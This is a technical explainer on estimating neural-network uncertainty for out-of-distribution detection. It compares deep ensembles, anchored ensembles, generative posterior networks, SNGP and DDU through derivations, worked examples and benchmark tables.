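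Dividing $D$ by $M$ gives the mutual information, so the two scores rank inputs identically. Both are bounded, because the mutual information for an ensemble of $M$ members is at most $\ln M$, or 1.61 nats for five members.

The members differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the training examples. An older technique, bagging, also gives each member its own dataset by drawing examples at random with replacement. Each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

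### Why members differ, and why they may not

The training loss of a deep network has many separate low regions, or basins, in the space of weights. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that networks trained from different initial weights and with different data orders reliably end up in different basins. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks trained from different initial weights learned very different functions, while snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions differ.

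Different basins explain why the members are not copies of each other, but a detector needs them to differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of where the extra disagreement can come from. In a set of handwritten digits, some corner pixels may be black in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero in training, so it has no effect on the training loss, but it does affect the prediction for a test image with a bright corner. The paper calls such weights extrapolation parameters.

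Ordinary training leaves an extrapolation parameter at its random starting value. Five networks will therefore respond to a bright corner in five different ways, and a detector relies on this disagreement. But the size of the disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights, which developers usually choose to make training easy. Many developers also use weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks the corner weights towards zero in every member. After enough training, the corner no longer affects the networks' outputs, so all five agree.

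De Mathelin and colleagues make the same criticism of ensembles in general. Small starting weights and weight decay keep the members' weights small, although networks with larger weights may fit the data equally well and extrapolate differently. Choosing settings by performance on ID validation data does not help, because that performance does not measure disagreement elsewhere. In one demonstration, the two classes formed interlocking crescents in a plane. Every member of a deep ensemble separated them with a nearly straight boundary, so the members agreed in the upper-left and lower-right corners, where there were no training points.

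Members can also agree because an unfamiliar input looks like a familiar one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a digit-trained ensemble on letters, and its members agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1.

### Randomised MAP sampling

Pearce and colleagues proposed a small change to the penalty that makes the disagreement depend on an explicit prior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution is the most plausible single setting of the weights, given a prior and the data. With a normal prior centred on zero, training with weight decay looks for this solution, and it pulls every member towards the same point. Randomised MAP sampling pulls each member towards a different point:

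1. Draw a random set of weights, called the anchor, from the prior.
2. Train a network to fit the data, with a penalty for moving away from the anchor.
3. Repeat with a new anchor for each member.

This is the parameter-regularised ensemble of the earlier comparisons. For regression with $N$ examples, member $j$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f(x_i;\theta_j)\big)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_k^2}\,\big(\theta_{j,k}-\theta^{\text{anc}}_{j,k}\big)^2$$

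where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the targets and $\sigma_k^2$ is the prior variance of weight $k$. Noisier data and a narrower prior both strengthen the pull of the anchor. For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error. Only the penalty acts on a corner weight, so the weight settles at its anchor. Across the ensemble the corner weights are then draws from the prior, which is the correct posterior for a weight that the data say nothing about.

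An example with a single weight shows what happens when the data do say something. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 4, and the data alone point to a value of 3 with variance 1. By Bayes' rule the posterior has a variance of $1/(1/4 + 1) = 0.8$ and a mean of $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$. A member with anchor $a$ minimises

$$(\theta - 3)^2 + \frac{(\theta - a)^2}{4}$$

and the minimum is at $\theta = 2.4 + 0.2a$. Anchors of −2, 0 and 2 give solutions of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8. The solutions are centred correctly, but their variance is only $0.2^2 = 0.04$ times the variance of the anchors. If the anchors come from the prior, that is $0.04 \times 4 = 0.16$, a fifth of the correct value. To get 0.8, the anchors would need a variance of 20.

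Pearce and colleagues proved the general version. If the prior and the likelihood (as a function of the weights) are both Gaussian, with covariances $\Sigma_{\text{prior}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{like}}$, the solutions are exact posterior samples when the anchors have the prior's mean and the covariance

$$\Sigma_{\text{anc}} = \Sigma_{\text{prior}}\,\big(I + \Sigma_{\text{like}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{prior}}\big)$$

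where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example this is $4 \times (1 + 1 \times 4) = 20$. For a deep network, however, nobody knows $\Sigma_{\text{like}}$, which describes how tightly the data constrain every combination of weights. In practice researchers drop the second term in the brackets and draw the anchors from the prior. The solutions then have covariance $\Sigma_{\text{post}}\,\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{post}}$, and Pearce and colleagues proved that the resulting variances are in general too small. Roderick and colleagues cite them for the opposite claim, that the approximation only overestimates the variance, but both the proof and the example above contradict it.

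Earlier versions of the method added noise to the training targets as well as to the centre of the prior. In the example, each member would also draw its own data value around 3, with variance 1. This adds $0.8^2 \times 1 = 0.64$ to the variance of the solutions, raising it from 0.16 to exactly 0.8. The method gives exact posterior samples in linear regression, but not in neural networks.

How much the approximation matters depends on how much data there are:

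| Evidence about the weight | Exact posterior variance | Variance with anchors from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 4 | 4 |
| Data with variance 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Data with variance 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.0024 |

The variance is correct where there are no data, and its relative error is largest where data are plentiful. This could be one reason the ensembles' intervals were so narrow on familiar superconductors. The error affects detection less because it doesn't change the order of the table's rows.

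When a model has several weights, drawing the anchors from the prior can change how inputs rank by predictive variance. Suppose a linear model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and the data leave the first variance at 1 but reduce the second to 0.1. The input (0.5, 0) depends only on the first weight and has an exact predictive variance of 0.25. The input (0, 2) depends only on the second and has an exact variance of 0.4. An ensemble with anchors drawn from the prior gives variances of 0.25 and 0.04 instead, so the input that uses the unseen feature now ranks higher. An ensemble that approximates the posterior less accurately can therefore be better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

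The proof also assumes that the likelihood has a single Gaussian peak, while the members of a real ensemble converge to different basins. Pearce and colleagues argue that many basins are equivalent, for example because swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged. They compared their ensemble on the Boston housing data with an exact Gaussian process, which describes the limit of an infinitely wide network. The difference shrank as they widened the networks and added members, but some remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

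The table compares three penalties in ensembles of five networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. It shows how often each ensemble was at least 90% confident, averaged over five runs.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Training images | "Edge" images | CIFAR photographs | MNIST digits | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 73.3% | 58.1% | 30.1% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Towards zero | 87.8% | 63.4% | 42.9% | 11.5% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
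| Towards anchors | 88.0% | 63.1% | 45.2% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

The two penalised ensembles made confident predictions about equally often on their training images. The anchored ensemble made them less often on photographs, digits and noise, with the largest relative gap on noise, as expected from the argument about unused weights. It had no advantage on the "edge" images, the unfamiliar category closest to the training data. Anchors in weight space seem to help mainly with far-OOD inputs.

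### Moving the penalty from weights to outputs

It is hard to choose a sensible prior over weights, because a weight has no meaning outside its network and many settings of the weights give the same function. An output-regularised ensemble compares predictions instead. Each member $f_j$ gets its own prior network $h_j$, which has random weights and stays fixed, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f_j(x_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{u}\big(f_j(\tilde x_u) - h_j(\tilde x_u)\big)^2$$

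The first sum is over the labelled examples, and the second is over a small random batch of unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_u$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A penalty on outputs needs unlabelled inputs because it constrains the ensemble members only at the inputs where it is computed. If it used only the labelled inputs, it would interfere with fitting the labels and leave the members unconstrained elsewhere. A penalty on weights doesn't need unlabelled inputs, since the weights determine the outputs at every input.

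Suppose a network could set its output at each input separately, and let $\beta = 0.1$, the value Roderick and colleagues list for their own method. At an input that has a label $y$ and also appears once in the penalty, the best output is $(y + 0.1h)/1.1$, which is 91% label and 9% prior network. At an input without a label, the best output is $h$, so the variance between members is 121 times as high there. Real networks cannot set their outputs separately, so some of this disagreement will spread to inputs that resemble the unlabelled ones.

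The choice of unlabelled inputs therefore determines where the ensemble learns to disagree. In a one-dimensional problem, Roderick and colleagues drew points at random from the interval of interest. Images drawn this way would be only noise, so they used real images, half of them from the OOD dataset, which affected the AUC as described earlier.

They also simplified the penalty by treating the prior network's outputs at different inputs as independent. The Bayesian derivation weights the gaps between $f_j$ and $h_j$ by the inverse covariance of those outputs, which accounts for how they vary together. They report that the simplification did not significantly degrade performance.

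### One network in place of an ensemble

Each new posterior sample from an ensemble requires training another network. The generative posterior network (GPN) of Roderick and colleagues instead learns the mapping from a prior function to the corresponding trained function. It is a single network $g(x, z)$ that takes an input $x$ and a code $z$, which in their experiments consisted of ten numbers. Training works like this:

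1. Draw 100 prior networks with random weights, and assign each one a random code.
2. Choose one of the codes, add noise from a standard normal distribution to it, and feed the result to $g$ along with the inputs.
3. Penalise $g$ for missing the labels on labelled inputs, and for departing from that code's prior network on unlabelled inputs.
4. Adjust both the weights of $g$ and the codes themselves, with a further penalty that keeps the codes roughly normally distributed.

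To get one posterior sample after training, a user draws a new code from a standard normal distribution and fixes it in $g$. The noise in step 2 makes neighbouring codes produce similar functions, so codes between the original 100 also produce usable functions. The network had roughly twice as many parameters as one ensemble member, or about a fifth as many as all ten. On a single graphics card, it reached a high AUC in much less training time than either kind of ensemble.

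Roderick and colleagues prove that the method's solutions are exact posterior samples if the anchors have the right mean and covariance. The proof assumes that the network's outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian when the weights are drawn from the prior, and that the observed targets are the outputs plus Gaussian noise. Both the prior and the likelihood are then Gaussian functions of the outputs, so the argument of Pearce and colleagues applies again. The first assumption is weaker than the one Pearce and colleagues made about the likelihood of the weights, and it holds exactly for linear models and for networks with an infinitely wide last layer.

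The theorem only partly supports GPN. It requires the larger anchor covariance, but GPN, like the anchored ensemble, uses the prior's covariance, so its variance will tend to be too small even under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also assumes a function that returns the MAP solution for any anchor. Experiments must test whether a network with a ten-number code can learn this mapping from 100 examples. If the network learns it badly, a new code may produce a function that fits the data but does not represent the posterior.

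Softmax violates the main assumption, because probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 cannot be jointly Gaussian. Roderick and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the raw scores before softmax, where a Gaussian prior is plausible. But the proof also requires each label to be a score plus Gaussian noise, and class labels are not. For classifiers, GPN is best regarded as a heuristic motivated by the regression theory.

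### Other sources of diversity

Some methods add a term to the loss that rewards disagreement. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), who made ensemble members repel each other in either their weights or their predictions. Other methods penalise agreement on artificial OOD inputs, such as random points in the input space. De Mathelin and colleagues object that the resulting disagreement may not carry over to other kinds of OOD input.

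Their own method, maximum weight entropy (MaxWEnt), does not need such inputs. It starts from a trained network and learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\text{training loss}(w)\big] - \lambda\,\text{entropy}(q)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the weights and $\lambda$ sets the value of extra spread. Consider one weight in a linear output layer, with normal noise of standard deviation $s$. If the mean square of the activation it multiplies is $A$, the noise raises the squared error by $As^2$ and the entropy by $\ln s$. The best value is

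$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2A}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.02$, a weight whose activation is typically 1 gets a spread of 0.1, and a weight whose activation is typically 0.01 gets a spread of 10. An unfamiliar input that strongly activates the second weight will produce widely varying predictions. Weight decay has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the weights that the training data hardly use. The formula gives an infinite spread to a corner weight with no activation, so the spread needs a separate limit, and in one version of the method de Mathelin and colleagues clip the weights.

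Another approach uses even less computation by keeping one trained network and measuring how far its predictions could move while remaining consistent with the training data. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) add a constant $t$ to the network's score for one class and find the lowest and highest values of $t$ that keep the training likelihood above a chosen fraction of its maximum. These two limits give an interval of plausible probabilities for that class. The method requires no retraining, so it works on large models for which an ensemble would be impractical. They note that training an ensemble to cover the plausible range is hard because trained networks tend to cluster near the best fit.

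For detection, this has a drawback that follows from the formula. If the network gives a class probability $p$, the shifted probability is

$$\frac{p\,e^t}{1 - p + p\,e^t}$$

and it depends on the input only through $p$. With shifts from −1 to 1, a probability of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.27 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 only becomes one from 0.973 to 0.996. If the network is 99% sure that a shoe is a 7, the interval is as narrow as for a real 7 with the same probability. The intervals therefore add no information about unfamiliarity beyond what the single network's probabilities already contain.

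### What each member costs

An ensemble of $M$ separate networks takes $M$ times as much computation to train and $M$ times as much storage as a single network, and it needs $M$ forward passes for every prediction. The members can train at the same time on different machines, so training need not take longer.

Several recent methods reduce the storage by sharing most weights among the members. BatchEnsemble multiplies shared weights by a simple pattern for each member, and LoRA-Ensemble adds a pair of small matrices per member to a frozen pretrained network. The singular-value ensemble of Turkoglu and colleagues goes further. It writes each weight matrix as

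$$W^{(m)} = U\,\Sigma^{(m)}\,V^{\top}$$

where every member shares the directions in $U$ and $V$, and only the strengths in the diagonal matrix $\Sigma^{(m)}$ differ. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 weights, but an extra member needs only 768 strengths and 768 bias terms. Each member also has its own small output layer.

Turkoglu and colleagues measured the cost of eight members on BERT, a language model, when it classified the sentiment of short texts:

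| Ensemble | Extra parameters | Computation per input (billion operations) | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 700% | 175.2 | 24.8 ms |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 10.3% | 175.2 | 21.9 ms |
| Singular-value ensemble | 1.0% | 175.2 | 21.9 ms |

Sharing weights almost eliminates the extra storage an ensemble needs, but it doesn't reduce the computation per prediction, because each input must still pass through every member. The current implementation also does not yet achieve the full memory saving, because it runs all the members in parallel on one graphics card.

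Sharing also limits how the members can differ. When built on random weights instead of a pretrained network, the singular-value ensemble did worst of the methods compared on CIFAR-100, because the shared directions carried no useful information. With the best pretrained network, it did better than the deep ensemble. Turkoglu and colleagues warn that the members can inherit misleading associations from the pretrained network. If they all do, their disagreement will not reveal the error.

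How many members an ensemble needs depends on its purpose. For accuracy, a few are enough. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Estimating disagreement takes more members. If the predictions of $M$ members are normally distributed, the typical relative error of their estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$. This error is 71% with five members, and it takes 37 members to halve the error obtained with ten. GPN can supply that many samples without further training, but each sample requires its own pass through the network.

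## How does a spectral-normalised Gaussian-process layer measure distance from the training data?

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes a single network's uncertainty grow with distance from the training data, and it needs only one pass through that network. Liu, Padhy and colleagues designed it to correct a fault in the usual output layer (*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, 2022).

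An ordinary classifier ends in a dense layer. The hidden layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called its features, and the dense layer gives class $k$ the score $h(x)^\top\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is a list of learned weights. The decision boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal. Moving away from the boundary widens the gap between the scores, which softmax turns into higher confidence. Confidence therefore depends on distance from the boundary, not on distance from the training data. If an input lies on the same side of the boundary as the training 7s but far beyond them, a digit classifier labels it a 7 with even more confidence than it labels them.

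Averaging several networks with this fault doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues argue that an ensemble mainly adds uncertainty near the decision boundary, where its members disagree about the boundary's exact position. They consider both distances useful, because inputs that are familiar but ambiguous can be identified by their distance from the boundary, and unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the data.

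### The case for a uniform prediction

The theoretical argument treats prediction as a game against nature. The model assigns class probabilities to every input, including OOD inputs, and a proper scoring rule determines its loss. A scoring rule is proper if predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. One example is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

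The training data contain no information about the labels of OOD inputs, so Liu and colleagues look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. They prove that the best strategy is to use the learned probabilities on ID inputs and give every class the same probability elsewhere.

With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a Brier score of 0.90 whatever the label is. A prediction that gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest equally has a score of almost 0 if that class is correct and 1.98 if it isn't. The uniform prediction is therefore safer against an opponent who always picks a label other than the confident class. But if the confident class is correct more than about 55% of the time, the confident prediction has the lower average score, which is better.

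Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on adversarial labels and on classes with clearly different meanings. Their counterexample is a pickup truck shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Favouring "truck" is sensible because CIFAR-10 has that class, but the image counts as OOD because pickup trucks are a separate class in CIFAR-100. The argument also depends on each OOD input having a correct label among the known classes, and a shoe shown to a digit classifier has none.

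To follow the optimal strategy, a model has to recognise inputs outside the training domain. Liu and colleagues conclude that it must be distance-aware, meaning that some summary of its predictions, such as entropy or variance, rises with distance from the training data. They define this distance as the average distance to the training inputs, which can make an empty region count as closer to the data than the training inputs themselves. For example, if the training inputs form a circle of radius 1, their average distance is 1 from the empty centre and 1.27 from a point on the circle. SNGP's Gaussian process avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends mostly on the nearest training examples.

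### Keeping inputs apart in the hidden layers

An output layer can respond only to distances between features, so the hidden layers must keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. When they don't, the result is the feature collapse described earlier, which ordinary training encourages. Liu and colleagues explain that driving the training loss towards zero stretches the features along the few directions that separate the classes, which leaves the network insensitive to changes in other directions. For example, a network that separates cats from lorries by the presence of wheels can do so without preserving the difference between a cat and a fox.

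To prevent collapse, they want the hidden layers to satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits how much distances can shrink or grow:

$$L_1\,d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,d(x,x')$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small, meaningless changes, such as pixel noise, from moving the features far.

SNGP obtains these limits from the structure of residual networks. Each block adds a correction to its input, $x \mapsto x + g(x)$, where $g$ is the residual branch. Suppose the branch has Lipschitz constant $\alpha$, meaning that its outputs for two inputs are never more than $\alpha$ times as far apart as the inputs. If the inputs are a distance $d$ apart, the branch can change that distance by at most $\alpha d$, so the block's outputs are between $(1-\alpha)d$ and $(1+\alpha)d$ apart. Distinct inputs therefore stay distinct if $\alpha$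 is below 1. The bound must be strict because $\alpha = 1$ allows $g(x) = -x$, which makes the block output zero for every input.

In a network with $L-1$ such blocks the limits multiply, which gives

$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{L-1} \qquad\qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{L-1}$$

The table shows the limits for 11 blocks.

| $\alpha$ | Smallest possible ratio of distances | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
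| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 0.00000000001 | 1,165 |
| 1 | 0 | 2,048 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, one pair of inputs could end up 177,147 times as far apart as another pair that started at the same distance. A network that satisfies the condition could therefore still map an unfamiliar image very close to a familiar one. The limits describe the worst case. A trained network may preserve distances much better, but only experiments can show whether it does.

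Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on each branch. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. After each training step, an algorithm called power iteration estimates this norm. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen bound $c$, spectral normalisation multiplies the matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$. ReLU never increases distances, so a branch's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the bounds on its matrices.

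In practice, researchers choose much looser bounds than the proof requires. Hofman and colleagues use a bound of 6.0 in their 2026 benchmark. Each residual branch of a ResNet-50 has three convolutional layers, so a bound of 6 on each layer allows the branch a Lipschitz constant of up to 6³ = 216. The proof then no longer guarantees a lower limit on distances, and only experiments can show whether the network is protected against collapse.

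Liu and colleagues don't enforce the strict condition, for two reasons. First, a network that compresses its input can't preserve distances exactly. A common Wide ResNet reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 640 features, so some different images must share the same features. Second, a very tight bound would push each block towards copying its input, leaving the network little capacity to learn. They therefore tune $c$ on validation data.

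Preserving pixel distances exactly would also be undesirable, because they correspond poorly to differences in content. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values but not what it shows. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Liu and colleagues prove that limits on surface distance imply limits on meaningful distance, but these are looser where the two distances disagree. They also recommend training on images distorted in various ways, to teach the network which changes to ignore.

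### A Gaussian process as the output layer

SNGP replaces the dense layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated before any data arrive. SNGP uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel on the features,

$$k(h,h') = e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$$

which is 1 for identical features and falls to 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A training example therefore reduces uncertainty about the function only at nearby features. Far from all the examples, the function keeps its prior mean of zero and its full prior variance.

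An exact Gaussian process needs the kernel value for every pair of training examples. For CIFAR's 50,000 training images, that means a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. Class labels also make the posterior impossible to calculate exactly. SNGP uses one approximation for the kernel matrix and another for the posterior.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a fixed layer of random cosines:

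$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\;\cos\big(W h(x) + b\big)$$

Here $D$ is the number of cosines, usually 1,024, and $\sigma^2$ sets the scale of the prior variance. The entries of $W$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed during training. Averaging $2\cos(w^\top h+b)\cos(w^\top h'+b)$ over all phases $b$ gives $\cos(w^\top(h-h'))$, and averaging that over normal $w$ gives the RBF kernel. The product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ therefore approximates $\sigma^2 k(h,h')$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 1,024 cosines, the typical error for distant points is about 0.03.

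The score for a class is now $\phi(x)^\top\beta$, a linear function of the random features, so the only unknowns in the output layer are the weights $\beta$. The Laplace approximation treats their posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. For two classes, its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, is

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i} a_i\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad a_i = \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

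Here $\tau$ is the strength of the prior, and $a_i$ is the weight of training example $i$, which depends on its predicted probability $\hat p_i$. The network trains in the ordinary way, and the sum accumulates batch by batch during the last pass through the data. A single inversion of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix then gives $\hat\Sigma$, and the variance of the score for a new input is

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\,\hat\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

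To turn this into a prediction, one can draw many scores from the normal distribution, apply softmax to each and average the results. This repeats only the last step and not the whole network. Liu and colleagues found that a formula did about as well:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\phi(x)^\top\beta}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right)$$

A higher variance shrinks all the scores towards zero, which brings the probabilities closer together.

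In a one-feature example, the decision boundary is at 0 and 100 identical training examples are at 1, each with a predicted probability of 0.9 for class A. We set $\sigma^2 = \tau = 1$, ignore the other class's examples and assume enough cosines to reproduce the kernel exactly. The table shows the results for a new input as it moves away from both the examples and the boundary.

| Distance from the examples | Dense layer, probability of A | SNGP, mean score | SNGP, variance | SNGP, probability of A |
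|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

As inputs move further from the training data, the dense layer becomes more confident, while SNGP's predicted probability approaches 0.5. Most of the change in SNGP comes from the mean score, which falls to zero along with the kernel. The variance alone has little effect at this scale, since a score of 5 with a variance of 1 still gives a probability of 0.986. The variance would have to be 100 to reduce that probability to 0.69.

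A drawback of the weight $a_i$ is that it makes the variance depend on how confidently the network fits its training data, as well as on how close those data are. The weight is 0.09 for an example with a probability of 0.9 but 0.0099 for one with a probability of 0.99. If the 100 examples had probabilities of 0.99, the variance at their own position would be 0.50 instead of 0.10.

The scale $\sigma$ affects how much the variance shrinks the scores. Liu and colleagues chose it on held-out ID data and found that it had little effect on detection, probably because rescaling all the variances leaves their order unchanged. Too large a value would flatten the probabilities but preserve that order, which could explain SNGP's flat entropy and high AUC on MNIST.

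### Tests in two dimensions

When a problem has only two input features, researchers can map a model's uncertainty over the whole input space and compare it with that of an exact Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues used two such problems: "two ovals", where each class is a long, thin cloud of points and a straight line separates the classes, and "two moons", where the classes form interlocking crescents. They trained on 500 points per class and excluded a separate cluster of OOD points from training.

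The experiment compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks, dropout with ten samples, and a network that had the Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation. Every network had 12 residual layers of 128 units each. The uncertainty score was $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, rescaled to equal 1 when $\hat p = 0.5$, where $\hat p$ is the highest averaged class probability.

The exact Gaussian process was confident near the training points and uncertain everywhere else. The ensemble and dropout were uncertain only in a band along the decision boundary, and both were confident about the OOD cluster. When only the output layer was changed, the decision boundary still strongly influenced the uncertainty. Adding spectral normalisation made the uncertainty map resemble that of the exact Gaussian process.

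This is good evidence that the two parts can work together as intended, but the setting is unusually favourable. Ordinary distance is meaningful in a plane, and the network expands two inputs to 128 units instead of compressing thousands of pixels. Also, the score measured total uncertainty, so the maps don't show whether the ensemble members' predictions differed more on the OOD cluster than on points like the training data.

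A separate one-dimensional test used the random cosines on their own. Their predictions closely followed those of an exact Gaussian process, with high variance away from the data, but had small ripples that the exact version lacked.

### A density fitted after training

In Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), Mukhoti and colleagues keep spectral normalisation but drop the Gaussian process. Their method works as follows:

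1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax layer.
2. Run the training set through it once and record the features of each image.
3. For each class, compute the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of its features.
4. Score a new image by the density of its features $z$ under the resulting mixture of normal distributions, and flag the image if the density is low.

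$$q(z) = \sum_y \pi_y\,\mathcal N(z;\,\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

The weight $\pi_y$ is the share of training images in class $y$. Separate covariances allow some classes to vary more than others. For example, a feature value 2 units from the class mean is unremarkable if the class has a standard deviation of 2, but is four standard deviations from the mean if the standard deviation is 0.5. A single covariance for all classes gave a higher AUC than separate covariances only when SVHN was the OOD set.

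Mukhoti and colleagues still use softmax for the class probabilities, because the mixture that best describes the features generally doesn't give the best-calibrated predictions. They use softmax entropy to measure how ambiguous an input is and the mixture's density to measure how unfamiliar it is.

They compared methods on a Wide ResNet, averaging over 25 training runs. The table gives AUCs.

| Method and score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
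|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| SNGP, predictive entropy | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

DDU had a higher AUC than SNGP on all five pairs, though by only 0.002 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. It roughly matched the five-network ensemble, except with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, where it did much better.

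This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian process, because the two methods used different scores. SNGP's predictive entropy includes ambiguity between classes, while DDU's density depends only on where the features lie. When Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, switching from the top class probability to a Dempster–Shafer score, which uses the size of the network's outputs before softmax, raised the AUC from 0.960 to 0.984. The higher figure is slightly above DDU's 0.979, though the two teams trained their networks separately.

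When Mukhoti and colleagues chose images to label from their pool of mostly ambiguous digits, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images and clearly outperformed SNGP, whose entropy does not separate ambiguous digits from unfamiliar ones. The researchers add that sampling from SNGP's output layer would not fully solve this, because SNGP does not model how the scores of different classes vary together.

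Liu and colleagues replied that DDU and similar methods are too computationally demanding for tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet. The objection has some merit, because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so covariance matrices for ImageNet's thousand classes contain about 4.2 billion numbers in total. Each class also has at most 1,300 training images, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix without some correction.

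But DDU is still feasible on ImageNet, as the results in the published version of its paper show. The OOD set was ImageNet-O, which contains images from other classes. With a ResNet-50, DDU had an AUC of 0.713, compared with 0.624 for the mutual information of three networks and 0.514 for softmax entropy. ImageNet-O favours DDU somewhat, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which puts softmax scores at a disadvantage. The test did not include SNGP.

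### Is spectral normalisation what helps?

Both methods assume that spectral normalisation produces better features. Mukhoti and colleagues support this with results from VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation. On ImageNet-O, its feature density had an AUC of 0.543, below the 0.606 of a three-network VGG-16 ensemble. But because VGG-16 lacks both, this result doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone may account for part of DDU's success, since they carry changes in the input through to the features.

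Removing one part of SNGP at a time is a more direct test. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that the Gaussian-process layer detected OOD images about equally well with and without spectral normalisation. The effects were larger on two tasks that didn't involve images. In the first, a BERT language model sorted users' requests into 150 known types, and the OOD inputs were requests of other types. In the second, a network identified ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences, and the OOD inputs came from 60 kinds discovered later. The table gives AUCs averaged over ten runs.

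| Network | User requests | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.672 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.964 | 0.671 |

Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian-process layer raised the AUC by 0.028 on requests and 0.018 on bacteria. The reported margins of error are about 0.01, so the gains are probably real but small. On bacteria, even the complete method detected unfamiliar inputs poorly.

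Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested SNGP as a whole, along with 16 other methods, in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They combined real tabular inputs with synthetic targets so that they could calculate the correct epistemic uncertainty for each model, which they define as the model's expected excess error across all functions that are plausible given the data. SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct uncertainty.

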